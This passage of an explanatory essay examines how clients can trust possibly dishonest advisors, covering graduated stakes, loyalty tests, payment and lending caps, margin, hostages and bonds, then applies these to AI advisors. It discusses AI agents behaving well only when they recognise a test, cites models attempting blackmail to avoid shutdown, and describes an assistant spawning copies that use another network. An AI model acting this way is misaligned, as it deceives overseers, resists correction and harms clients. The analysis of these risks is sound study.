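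The players were students, playing two rounds for a few cents a point, and either could betray the other. Hua and Watson cite a 2019 experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan with open-ended partnerships, which are closer to a client's relationship with an advisor. In that experiment, people with good reason to distrust each other built trust when they could start small and raise the stakes gradually.

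### Exposing an enemy or keeping him honest

The slow schedules described above are meant to make enemies betray early. Atakan and colleagues studied how rising stakes can instead keep someone with bad motives behaving well. In their model, the advisor is honest and the person receiving the advice may be biased, so the results apply to dishonest advisors only by analogy.

The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. With a large conflict, they stay tiny for a long time and climb steeply towards the end. Both sides also prefer to spread the stakes over as many decisions as possible. At each decision, the biased receiver may give in to temptation, and the first time she does, she is exposed and gets no more useful advice. The chance of this is just high enough that each good decision improves her reputation at the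 right speed. The advisor doesn't try to expose her at once because he is better off advising even a biased receiver than nobody.

A client might accept a similar bargain with a doubtful advisor if years of good service were worth more than the loss from a final betrayal. But if the limit rises steeply towards the end, the largest sum is at risk when the advisor has the least future business to protect. If losing that sum could ruin the client, the client should prefer the slow schedule, or no rise at all.

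Fraudsters can exploit lenders who raise limits quickly for good behaviour. In bust-out fraud, a fraudster opens credit card accounts, often under a false or stolen identity, uses them normally and pays on time. Once the lenders raise his limits, he quickly spends up to every limit and disappears. Some fraudsters also pay off a card with a cheque that later bounces, so that they can spend the limit a second time before the bank notices.

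Lenders aren't necessarily careless to raise limits in this way. Hua and Watson note that loans also grow gradually in the lending model in Sobel's 1985 paper on friends and enemies. The danger is in raising limits too fast. Suppose a bank doubles a $1,000 limit every year for a customer who pays on time, and a fraudster values a dollar next year at 80 cents today. After five years the limit is $32,000, which is worth about $10,500 to him now, so he has a strong reason to keep paying until then. To remove that reason, the bank would have to keep increases to 25 per cent a year or less, which would bring the limit to only about $3,050 after five years. An honest customer who wanted more credit would probably go to another bank. A bank that wants to raise limits faster needs evidence other than punctual payments, such as the customer's income and what he owes elsewhere.

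### Raising the limit after a test

A test can present an advisor with what looks like a large opportunity while putting nothing at risk. The family firm could have asked someone to pose as a new client with $1 million to invest. If the accountant had recommended his own property company without mentioning that he owned it, the firm would have learned at almost no cost what it had not learned from ten years of leases and tax returns.

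*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes to set AI agents' spending limits by tests of this general kind instead of by their records, because an agent with high ratings for easy tasks may fail at hard ones. Auditors would test whether the agent follows its instructions when it has little context, whether it rejects invented facts, and whether it changes its position for good reasons when an ethical dilemma puts it under pressure. Each score corresponds to a level, and the lowest of the three levels sets the agent's spending limit. To move up a level, the agent must pass harder versions of the tests.

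The scores also lose value with age. If they decay at 10 per cent a month, a score of 0.8 counts as only 0.44 after six months. If the agent's level requires 0.5, it must retake the tests within about five months or drop to a lower level. Auditors also run surprise tests, more often at higher levels, and an agent that fails one loses its level at once. Any change to the agent's software cancels its certificate, so an operator can't certify a harmless version and then replace it while keeping the certificate.

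The proposal has three weaknesses as a protection for clients. It limits the penalties in an agent's contracts, not what clients can lose, so an agent with a $1,000 penalty might still control $100,000 of a client's money. It covers only tasks whose results a machine can check, which rules out much of what clients want from an advisor, including strategic consulting, which the paper excludes. And the tests measure whether an agent withstands pressure and trickery, not whether it is loyal. An agent planning a betrayal could follow instructions and reject false claims as well as any other. Nobody had tried the scheme in a real or simulated market when the paper appeared in February 2026.

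Even a test that did measure loyalty would be reliable only if the advisor did not recognise it. Suppose a friend passes every test, while an enemy passes only those he recognises. If an enemy would recognise half the tests, each pass doubles the odds that the advisor is a friend, and ten passes raise a one-in-three chance to 99.8 per cent. If an enemy would recognise nine tests in ten, ten passes raise it only to 59 per cent. If he would recognise them all, passes are no evidence of loyalty, however large the sums in the tests appear to be.

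Even the 99.8 per cent assumes that recognising one test doesn't help an enemy recognise the next. If half of all enemies can spot every test and the other half can spot none, the first pass doubles the odds that the agent is not an enemy, and the next nine add nothing. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* relies on a changing stock of questions, surprise timing and several AI models as judges. These make it harder to memorise answers or prepare for a known test date, but they don't stop an agent from noticing that it is being tested and behaving well until the test is over.

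Tests that an advisor can't recognise also give him a reason to hold back when the opportunity is real, even if he is an enemy. Suppose cheating on a real decision carries the same gains and risks for the accountant as before, but cheating on a test gains him nothing and is certain to expose him. On a $400,000 decision, he does better by staying honest if at least one in six such opportunities is a test. On a $1 million decision, at least 63 per cent would have to be tests, so the firm would need to stage more tests than it had real opportunities.

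## Do limits on stakes hold in practice?

Few clients could run that many tests. Banks and exchanges usually cap the stakes instead, and their experience shows when a cap holds and how people get around it.

### Contactless cards

A thief with a stolen contactless bank card can pay by touching it to a shop's terminal until the owner reports it missing. British banks limit the loss by requiring a PIN for any single payment over £100, and before payments made without the PIN total more than £300. With only the first limit, the thief could keep making £100 payments. The second stops him after three, or sooner if the owner has used the card since last entering the PIN. But the limits apply to each card separately, so a thief who steals four cards can spend up to £1,200.

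Before April 2020, the usual maximum for a contactless payment was £30, according to *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), a discussion paper from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Banks raised it to £45 early in the pandemic. The FCA's *PS21/2* then raised the legal maximum from £45 to £100 and the limit on the total from £130 to £300. The change came in October 2021, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*.

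UK Finance, the banks' trade association, publishes fraud figures for these years in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The last column below shows the report's total for losses on lost and stolen cards divided by the number of cards.

| Year | Usual limit per payment | Card fraud in UK shops | Average loss per lost or stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £30 | £64.3m | £206 |
| 2020 | £30, then £45 | £48.9m | £245 |
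| 2021 | £45, then £100 | £48.3m | £237 |
| 2022 | £100 | £72.0m | £250 |
| 2023 | £100 | £88.7m | £262 |
| 2024 | £100 | £85.3m | £253 |
| 2025 | £100 | £86.3m | £244 |

Fraud in shops was 38 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2019, and has changed little since. The higher limit probably helped thieves, but the figures don't isolate its effect. They include payments made with a stolen PIN, and lockdowns closed many shops in 2020 and 2021. The average loss per card was only about a fifth higher in 2025 than in 2019, although the limit per payment had more than tripled.

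Contactless fraud came to £46.8 million in 2025, 8 per cent more than the year before, but this is small compared with contactless spending. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) gives a loss of about 1.3p for every £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for unauthorised fraud of all kinds.

Despite this record, the regulator has abolished the fixed limits. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) allows banks, since 19 March 2026, to skip the PIN for any contactless payment they identify as low-risk, and to set their own limits or none. 84 per cent of the members of the public who responded to the proposal opposed it, many because they feared more fraud. The FCA replied that banks must still reimburse customers for most unauthorised payments, so a bank that sets its limit too high will pay for the mistake itself. This is a good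 reason to let banks choose, because whoever sets a cap will set it more carefully if they also bear the loss.

The FCA had estimated that if every bank raised its limits to £150 a payment and £450 in total, fraud could rise by up to £31.3 million a year. It thought this very unlikely, and so far banks have been cautious. UK Finance had told the regulator that a higher limit would bring little economic benefit and might encourage card theft. In its guidance on the new rules, UK Finance says most customers will see no immediate change. Total unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), but the fall is not evidence about the effect of higher limits if few banks have introduced them.

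Most large banks also let customers set a lower limit on their own cards. Fewer than 1 per cent of eligible customers have done so, which suggests that a cap protects few people if they have to set it themselves.

A limit on contactless payments can't protect customers whom a fraudster persuades to send money. UK Finance recorded £576.4 million of losses from such scams in 2025, about twelve times the losses from contactless fraud. Romance scams, in which the victim believes they are in a relationship with the fraudster, involved an average of 9.7 payments and an average loss of about £6,200. The payments were usually small at first, while the fraudster built up trust. To stop these scams, a bank would have to limit the total that a customer can send to one new acquaintance, and some customers would object.

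### What a bank may lend to one borrower

Banks have to limit their own risks as well as their customers'. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that national regulators turn into law. Its large-exposures standard, published in 2014 and due to take effect in 2019, limits what a bank can have at risk with one borrower to 25 per cent of the bank's Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The limit is 15 per cent when one of the world's most important banks lends to another. A bank must also report to its supervisor any exposure of 10 per cent or more.

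A bank with $1 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore risk at most $250 million on one borrower. If the borrower repays nothing, the bank loses a quarter of its capital and survives. The limit covers loans, bonds, derivatives and guarantees together, so the bank can't lend a company $250 million and then guarantee another $250 million of its debts.

The limit would be easy to evade if it applied to each company separately. A property developer could set up five companies and have each borrow $100 million from the same bank. Each loan would be only 10 per cent of the bank's capital, but if the developer went bankrupt or turned out to be a fraud, the bank could lose all $500 million. The standard therefore counts borrowers as one if one of them controls the others, or if the failure of one would probably bring down another. A parts maker that sells most of its output to one car company may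 count as the same borrower as that company, even though they have different owners.

Control usually shows up in share registers, but dependence is harder to see. The standard requires banks to look for dependence only when they have more than 5 per cent of their capital at risk with a single borrower. Twelve companies that all depend on the same customer could each borrow $40 million from the example bank, $480 million in total, without triggering that check.

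How well a lending cap works can depend on who counts as one borrower. During the pandemic the British government guaranteed most of the value of loans to large businesses, and the finance company Greensill could lend up to £50 million to any one group under the scheme. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that Greensill had made seven loans, worth £350 million in all, to companies linked to a single metals group. The state-owned bank that ran the scheme investigated and suspended the guarantees, but Greensill had already paid out the money.

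### Leeson and Kerviel

Traders at a bank work under limits on their bets, and a trader who breaks one can lose more than the bank owns. Nick Leeson worked for the British bank Barings in Singapore, trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Barings thought he was making nearly riskless profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. It allowed him no unhedged positions overnight, and no more than 200 contracts on the Nikkei share index during the day. When Barings collapsed in February 1995, he held about 61,000 of these contracts and had lost more than £800 million.

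The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the failure and published its report that July. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. He put his losing trades into account 88888 and had that account left out of the main reports to London. In 1994 Barings' own auditors warned that one man should not run both sides of the business, but he still ran both when the bank failed.

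His managers could have discovered the losses without seeing the account, because the exchanges required deposits on his contracts and London kept sending the money. By the end it had sent £742 million, more than twice the group's reported capital, for a business that was supposed to carry almost no risk. Managers were less inclined to question him because of his record of large profits, which he had falsified.

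Barings also exceeded the limit on large exposures. British banks had to tell the Bank of England before risking more than 25 per cent of their capital in one place. A Bank official informally let Barings go above that level at the Osaka exchange and set no new ceiling.

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, exceeded his desk's limit even though separate staff recorded and checked the trades. The limit for the whole desk was €125 million on its net position, meaning its bets on rising prices minus its bets on falling ones. By January 2008 he alone had bet about €50 billion on European share indices, more than the bank's capital. He made his net position look small by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction, then cancelled or replaced them before anyone asked the other party to confirm them. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed his real positions.

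The bank's internal investigators found that about 75 alerts had pointed to his trades over a year and a half. Staff usually dealt with each one separately and accepted his explanation. The bank did not limit the gross size of his bets, which fake offsetting trades could not have hidden, and did not systematically review cancelled trades. A limit on losses would not have caught him either, because he hid his results as well as his positions. He was more than €2 billion down in mid-2007 and about €1.4 billion up by the end of the year. The bank uncovered the fraud within days of asking a supposed trading partner about some of the trades and being told they did not exist.

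Neither man seems to have joined his bank planning to ruin it, so these are not pure cases of someone building trust in order to betray it. But someone who had planned a betrayal could have used the same methods. A limit works only if the figures checked against it come from a source the trader can't alter, such as the exchange, the bank holding the money or the other party to the trade.

### Margin

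Futures exchanges combine a cap with collateral. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of each contract and pays the winner even if the loser defaults. To protect itself, it takes a deposit, called initial margin, from both sides. Every day it also collects that day's losses from the losing side and passes them to the other, so large debts can't build up unnoticed.

If a trader fails to pay, the clearing house takes over his contracts and closes them, which may take several days. The deposit has to cover what the contracts could lose in that time. International standards require it to be large enough in at least 99 per cent of cases. If daily price changes are independent and follow a normal distribution, that means

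deposit = 2.33 × σ × √n × value of the position

where σ is the typical daily price change (its standard deviation) and n is the number of days needed to close the position. On a $1 million position whose price typically moves by 1 per cent a day, the deposit is about $33,000 if closing takes two days and $52,000 if it takes five.

The deposit also limits how many positions a trader can hold. A trader with $330,000 can hold ten of these positions if each takes two days to close. If prices become twice as volatile, the deposit doubles and he can hold only five. The clearing house doesn't need to know whether he is honest, because he would gain by walking away from a losing position only if he had lost more than his deposit. The deposit is large enough to make that rare.

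Margin can still fail when a position is unusually large, because selling it takes longer and pushes the price down further. In September 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. His deposit fell €114 million short of the losses, and a fund the other members had paid into covered most of the shortfall.

A trader can also spread bets among several lenders. The American investment firm Archegos had borrowed heavily from several banks to bet on the same few shares, and no bank could see its total position. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. The bets did not go through a clearing house, and the deposits Credit Suisse held had not kept pace with the growing value of the positions.

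Margin protects only the party that collects it. The Singapore exchange demanded deposits on Leeson's contracts, and Barings paid them. The deposits protected the exchange against a default by Barings, but they did not protect Barings from Leeson.

### A cap on the accountant

The family firm could try to restrain its accountant by limiting the stakes to $320,000, the highest amount at which self-interest would keep him honest. Whether this works depends on how the firm applies the limit.

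The limit has to cover the total amount the firm has invested on his advice and not yet checked. If it applied only to each investment separately, he could recommend three $320,000 investments in the same month. He would stand to gain $480,000, while his expected loss would still be only $160,000.

A limit on stakes also has to treat parties who act together as one. If a firm limits how much money each company can receive, one person could get around the limit by using three companies that he owns. The firm needs to know who owns each company, and it can't rely on him to disclose that.

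Someone other than the accountant has to enforce the limit. If he keeps the firm's books, he can record a fake sale and appear to be back under $320,000. The firm's bank could refuse payments above the limit and send its statements to the owners instead of him.

Finally, the limit has to apply to the total amount the firm could lose. Suppose the firm invests $100,000 in the property company, but he also persuades it to guarantee the company's $2 million mortgage. The investment is well within the limit, but the firm could lose $2.1 million.

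### The cost of refusing business

A cap causes little inconvenience when few transactions come near it. The FCA reports that 82 per cent of contactless payments are below £25 and more than 90 per cent are below £50, so the £100 limit delays few shoppers, and they only have to enter a PIN.

Lending limits make large loans harder to arrange. A bank with $1 billion of capital has to turn away a sound company that wants to borrow $400 million, or find other banks to share the loan, which takes time and means splitting the profit. Margin ties up money that firms could use elsewhere, and clearing houses demand more of it when markets are in trouble. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, the initial margin they required rose by roughly $300 billion, when many firms were already short of cash.

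For the family firm, a $320,000 limit would leave $680,000 of the warehouse money in the bank. If good advice would earn 3 percentage points a year more than a deposit account, the limit costs $20,400 a year. Without it, a dishonest accountant would take $500,000. The limit is therefore worth a year's delay if the chance that he is dishonest is more than about 4 per cent, and five years' delay if it is more than about 20 per cent. The firm could also divide the money among several advisors, each with a limit of $320,000, as long as they were not working together.

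## What could an AI advisor itself forfeit?

A client who wants to entrust an advisor with more than a cap allows has to make sure the advisor has more to lose. The accountant could post a bond of $425,000. An AI advisor couldn't, because the law doesn't let it own money or property. But people without money have made their promises believable by putting at risk something else they would hate to lose.

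### Hostages

Schelling imagines a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his prisoner go, but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. If the prisoner then went to the police, he would risk ruining himself too.

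Rulers once exchanged hostages for similar reasons, and Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He distinguished commitments that help two parties trade from threats against a rival, and observed that both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. For example, a restaurant owner who decorates his premises in a chain's colours loses most of what he spent if the chain drops him for serving bad food.

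Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the example of an employer who is deciding whether to spend heavily on training a new employee, who might then take the training to another firm. If the employee buys a house near his work, leaving becomes expensive for him. In Raub's simplest model, a hostage makes it safe to trust someone if

K > T − R

where K is what the hostage is worth to the person who gives it, T is what he gets by abusing trust and R is what he gets by honouring it. If a distant job would be worth $15,000 more to the employee, and moving again would cost him $20,000, he stays. This is the no-betrayal condition for a single transaction in which a betrayer always loses the hostage.

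The formula leaves out what the hostage is worth to the other side. The employer gains nothing when the employee has to sell his house, which is often an advantage because the employer then has no reason to accuse him falsely. By the same reasoning, a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one to an ally as a hostage should send the one the ally would less like to keep. But a pledge with no value to the client can't repay the client's losses after a betrayal.

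The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. A kidnapper who exposes his former prisoner's crime may lead the police to himself. If the prisoner expects him to keep quiet for that reason, the threat guarantees nothing.

### Digital collateral

In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested a pledge that mattered to the borrower but was almost worthless to the lender. They worked with Fenix International, which sells solar power systems on credit to homes in Uganda. Fenix can switch a system off remotely when a customer falls behind on payments and switch it back on when the customer pays. It rarely repossesses systems because reaching remote homes costs too much and it has little use for old equipment.

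Fenix also lent money for school fees to customers who had finished paying for their systems. The researchers randomly divided 3,300 interested customers into four groups. The first was offered a loan on the condition that Fenix could switch off their power whenever they fell behind. The second was offered the same loan without that condition. The third was offered the loan with the condition, but those who accepted learned afterwards that Fenix would not apply it. The fourth received no offer. Borrowers were to repay in 100 daily payments of a little under $1.

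After 200 days, 66 per cent of the borrowers who could lose their power had repaid in full, compared with 47 per cent of those who could not. The researchers used the borrowers who got the pleasant surprise to separate two causes of the improvement. About two-thirds came from the incentive to pay. The rest came from sorting, since 44 per cent of customers accepted the loan with the condition and 51 per cent without it, and those who were put off seem to have been worse risks. The estimate for sorting is the less certain of the two.

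Even borrowers without the condition risked losing access to further loans, because Fenix refused them to customers who didn't repay on time. The threat of losing their light therefore improved repayment beyond what the value of a good record had achieved. The Kenyan water-tank experiment found no such effect, perhaps because the farmers could still lose the tank.

The loans helped families. Households offered a loan enrolled 91 per cent of their school-age children, compared with 88 per cent in the control group, and spent 26 per cent more on each child's schooling. But the median household that had pledged its solar system was locked out of it for 50 of the first 200 days. Lockouts left the household without light and gave Fenix nothing it could sell, so Gertler and colleagues conclude that the harshest lockout is not necessarily the best.

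*Digital Collateral* (2024) reports that the lockout raised the annual return of the lender, Fenix, by 49 percentage points. The working paper version reported an increase of 38 points and found that Fenix still lost money on the secured loans, having accepted riskier customers and lent larger sums than usual for the experiment.

A developer can suspend an AI system about as cheaply as Fenix can switch off a lamp. But the family loses an evening of light that it can't get back, while a paused program can resume exactly where it stopped.

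### What a forfeit requires

A possible loss can restrain an AI advisor only if four conditions hold. The AI must value what it could lose, in the sense that it would give up other things to keep it, whether or not it feels anything. It must expect to lose the thing if it misbehaves and to keep it otherwise. It must act on that expectation. And it must still be the same party when the penalty falls. Nobody needed to check these conditions for a Ugandan family with one home solar system, but each is open to doubt for an AI.

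Penalties during training don't have to meet these requirements. A low score for lying changes the model directly, whether or not the model foresaw the score. A forfeit doesn't change the finished model, so it can affect the model's behavior only if the model expects it.

It is hard to find out what a model values. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI agent's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes this process. A developer can ask a model what it would hate to lose, but training also shapes the answer. Observing what the model gives up would be more informative. In Uganda, the households that valued an extra day of electricity most were also less willing to accept a loan that put their electricity at risk.

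Even an AI that clearly values staying in use has little to forfeit if it expects to be replaced anyway. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to shut it down or reprogram it, so the threat of a further penalty adds nothing. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent likely to replace a model this year even if it behaves perfectly, and 98 per cent likely if it cheats. Cheating then lowers the model's chance of staying in use by only 8 percentage points, so the threat of replacement would deter it only if staying in use were worth at least 12.5 times what it could gain by cheating.

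An AI may also respond to a threat by fighting it. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those models responded to an expected loss, but in a way that would make a client less safe. A larger penalty gives an AI more reason to behave well, but also more reason to mislead or disable whoever might impose it.

### Six things an AI might lose

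An AI advisor could forfeit its **continued deployment**. Dismissal is the simplest penalty, but it is weak when only one client imposes it, because a model that serves a million clients loses almost nothing when one leaves. The developer could withdraw the model everywhere, but would lose income and inconvenience all the honest users. An AI that understood this might doubt that the developer would carry out the threat.

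An AI advisor could forfeit some of its **computing budget**. Arbel and colleagues argue that computing power is useful to an AI agent whatever its goals, because the agent can't run without it. A developer can also fit the penalty to the offence by taking away an hour's worth or a year's worth. However, an advisor that cares only about finishing today's task has no use for computing power tomorrow. And an agent that steals $600,000 can buy far more computing power than most clients would have allotted to it.

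An AI advisor could forfeit its future influence. If it cares about the distant future, it might behave well now so that people will listen to it later. This is the most dangerous incentive to rely on, because a hostile AI waiting for a larger opportunity to do harm would have the same motive.

An AI advisor could forfeit the **preservation of its weights**, the numbers, set in training, that largely determine how it behaves. Keeping weights costs little and deleting them costs almost nothing, so they resemble Raub's hostage if the model values them. But after a serious betrayal, investigators would want to keep the weights as evidence, and if the developer has published them, nobody can delete every copy. A developer that promises to preserve all its retired models, however they behaved, gives up this penalty, though the promise may give a model less reason to resist retirement.

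**Money held in trust.** A trustee could hold a sum for the AI to direct to some purpose, such as buying computing time or supporting a charity. Unlike the other pledges, money could repay an injured client. The money restrains the AI only if the AI cares about the purpose and believes the trustee will pay.

An AI advisor could forfeit its standing in a registry. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes listing each agent with a hash of its design and weights, a short code computed from them. An exact copy has the same hash, so it can't pass as a different model. But changing a single weight produces a new hash. The altered model would have to pass the registry's tests again, but it could then avoid being linked to the old model's misconduct unless its training record revealed the connection. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions and memories that an operator adds later, which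 may be what made the agent misbehave.

The registry works better when one agent hires another. Both must be certified for the level of work involved, and the agent that delegates is liable for the other's violations, so it can't protect its own standing by having a subordinate break the rules.

### Why pledging a reputation adds little

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) notes that AI agents have no assets for a lender to seize, and that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine them. Xu proposes that they instead pledge "reputation capital", a score stored on a blockchain that sums up how well an agent has done its past work. Defaulting on a loan would damage the agent's score.

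The no-betrayal condition already includes the loss of reputation, because an advisor whose betrayal is discovered loses his good name whether or not he pledged it. A formal pledge would give the accountant nothing more to lose, so the firm would still need the full bond before it could safely hand him the million.

Recording a default automatically could still help if more people learned of it as a result. If only half of the accountant's other clients would otherwise have heard about a betrayal, a public record that all of them consult would increase what he stands to lose. But an agent in Xu's system creates its own identity, and can create another when the first has a bad score. Xu also wants separate scores for separate kinds of work. This is sensible for judging skill, but an agent that stole from an investor might keep its good score as a programmer.

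An advisor who built his reputation to exploit it has already decided that the gain is worth more than the reputation, so pledging his reputation won't stop him.

### Copies, resets and new versions

Arbel and colleagues tell a story about a household that asks an AI assistant to improve its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and send out a group of smaller ones. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the smaller models no longer exist and no system identifies itself as the one named in the logs, so there is no obvious party to penalise.

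Penalizing a single copy of an AI can fail to deter theft even when the culprit is known. Suppose 1,000 copies share one goal, and each has a computing budget worth $100. One copy steals $50,000 and spends it on the common goal. Confiscating that copy's budget costs the group only $100. To deter the theft, the penalty would have to include the other copies' budgets too. An 80% chance of losing all the budgets, worth $100,000 in total, would give the group an expected loss of $80,000, which is more than the theft brings in.

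But a group of 1,000 attracts more false accusations. If each honest copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly blamed in a given month, the group has a 63 per cent chance of losing everything that month even if no copy cheats. A theft raises that chance to about 93 per cent, so it adds only about $29,400 to the group's expected loss, and stealing $50,000 is profitable again. Collective punishment works only if false accusations are very rare, and it is unfair if the copies don't share a goal.

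If an operator erases an agent's memory after each job, the agent that suffers the penalty has no record of the offence. The penalty can still deter, but only if the agent cares beforehand what will happen to the software after the reset. The same applies when a developer replaces a model and penalizes the new version for what the old one did. A person who cheats at 40 usually cares what happens to him at 50, but a model may not care what happens to its successor, especially if the successor has different goals.

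Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, to give penalties a lasting target. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Its acts would have legal force only with its digital certificate. The managing AI would hold the certificate and could give narrower permissions to other AIs. A court could take the company's assets even if the AI copies running it were replaced.

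One prediction is that managers will share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because anyone else might waste or steal the assets. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and computing power. The survivors would then each act like a single agent with something to lose.

This is a reasonable prediction for companies that have been competing for years, but a client would also face new ones. An A-corp with $500 in its account has little more to lose than an AI with no account. A manager that planned one large theft could also spend the assets before anyone sued. For an advisor, a court or trustee would have to keep enough of the company's money out of its manager's reach for as long as a betrayal might take to discover.

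### The case for AI property

Salib and Goldstein make a broader case for giving AI systems something to lose. They model violent conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability as a game in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AIs. The payoff figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on which outcomes each side prefers.

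| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. They would each get 3,000 if they left each other alone.

A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose people could still make AIs work for them, but had to treat them well enough that obedient AIs got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and people would rather use them than leave them alone and get 3,000. But small changes to the figures ruin this. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving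 obedient AIs alone. AIs would also have reason to fear that people would repeal the law when it became burdensome.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI might sell a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Both sides would gain from each trade, and an attack would end all future trades. The value of those future trades would be the AI's continuation value in the no-betrayal condition. Nobody could enforce a contract against all-out war, because there might be no court left afterwards, but courts could enforce many small bargains.

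Schelling pointed out that a company's right to be sued is a power to make promises, since nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts. Similarly, he noted that a builder with no assets may not be able to get a contract because he couldn't pay damages. An AI advisor is in the builder's position. People also have trouble making believable promises to an AI, because it can't sue them if they break their word. Letting AIs sue would make it easier for people to offer them a believable reward.

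AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* warns that if AIs lack legal personhood, it could be harder to hold anyone liable when a highly autonomous AI causes harm, because no person or company may have been at fault. Laws against AI personhood would rule out this solution before anyone knows whether it is needed.

### Objections to paying an AI

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on trade being worth more to an AI than what it could take. They expect people to have something to offer for a long time, because even an AI that did everything better might gain by buying some kinds of work from people and concentrating on others. But they accept that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people. On a smaller scale, an advisor with $10,000 of future trade to lose may still steal $1 million.

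Any payment to an AI advisor is hard to set when its preferences are uncertain. A client who knows that an accountant likes money can calculate a bond. But if a client puts $100,000 in trust for an AI that doesn't care about money, the AI has nothing to lose.

The AI must also believe the promise. If it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the trustee will pay, the promised $100,000 is worth only $20,000 to it. With a 0.8 chance of a penalty, that would deter only thefts of up to $16,000. A person could check whether the trustee had paid others, but an AI that starts each conversation without memories has to rely on what it is told, often by the people whose promise is in doubt. They could direct it to a bank statement or a public register, but they may also control what it sees there. If developers often test their models with invented rewards, a model has good reason to doubt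 real ones.

The most serious objection is that property would help a hostile AI, which could rent computers its developer doesn't control or pay people to act for it. Keeping the money in trust until the AI has finished its work reduces this danger, but a hostile AI would behave well until the money was released and then spend it on the betrayal. Restricting the money to harmless purposes would be safer, but a hostile AI, which most needs restraint, might care too little about such money to be restrained by the prospect of losing it.

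### Do penalties make AI agents more honest?

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) studied deception in an online marketplace where sellers could exaggerate the quality of their goods. A seller who stakes a claim puts up something of value and loses it if the claim is false. In an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales, they found that staked claims limited deceptive strategies.

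This supports using bonds in markets where AI agents trade, because the people who own those agents can lose the money. It is not direct evidence that an AI agent would become more honest to protect its own budget. Such stakes also work best on claims that someone can check, such as the size of a battery, and much advice can't be checked that way.

Telling a model that it will be fined is a weak test of whether it cares about losing money. Models learn from human writing, in which people who face a fine tend to be careful, so the word "fine" might make a model more careful even if it had no interest in the money. A better test would vary the chance of being caught. Suppose an agent could skim $50 from a client's account but would lose $200 of its own computing budget if an auditor noticed. An agent that weighed the gain against the expected loss would steal if the auditor checked one account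 in ten, when the expected loss is $20, and stay honest if the auditor checked one in two, when it is $100. An agent that behaved equally well in both cases might be honest for other reasons, or might have realised that it was being tested.

The Ugandan design could help separate these explanations. Researchers could let some agents accept work on the condition that they might lose their budget, then, before the work began, tell half of them that the condition no longer applied. If that half cheated more than the rest, the threat had been restraining the agents still under it. The agents would have to believe both announcements and have some later use for the budget. Otherwise, similar cheating in both groups might only mean that the agents did not believe what they were told or did not value the budget.

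## Can a developer or insurer post the bond for an AI?

An AI advisor may have nothing it would mind losing, but its developer, the business that deploys it, and any insurer behind them all have something to lose. If one of them posts the bond, the client can get its money back after a betrayal. Whether the bond also makes betrayal less likely depends on what that company can do about the AI.

### Owing more than you own

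A person or company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He treats that harm as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. A precaution that makes the accident ten percentage points less likely is worth $10,000 to the possible victims but only $3,000 to him, so he will skip it if it costs more than $3,000.

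He also has little reason to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for a $100,000 policy would go toward covering the $70,000 that he could never have paid anyway. People who can't pay for the harm they cause are therefore among the least likely to buy insurance, even though their victims most need them to have it.

An AI that owns nothing is the extreme case of a defendant that can't pay, since it has no money to lose in a court judgment of any size. The firm that runs it may also be unable to cover the losses, for example if it is a start-up with $200,000 in the bank whose AI advises on million-dollar investments.

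One remedy is to make a solvent party pay, as the law does when it holds employers liable for harm their employees do. Shavell notes that this reduces risk only as far as the solvent party has its own assets at stake and can control whoever might do the harm. An insurer has the assets, but its control depends on what it can observe.

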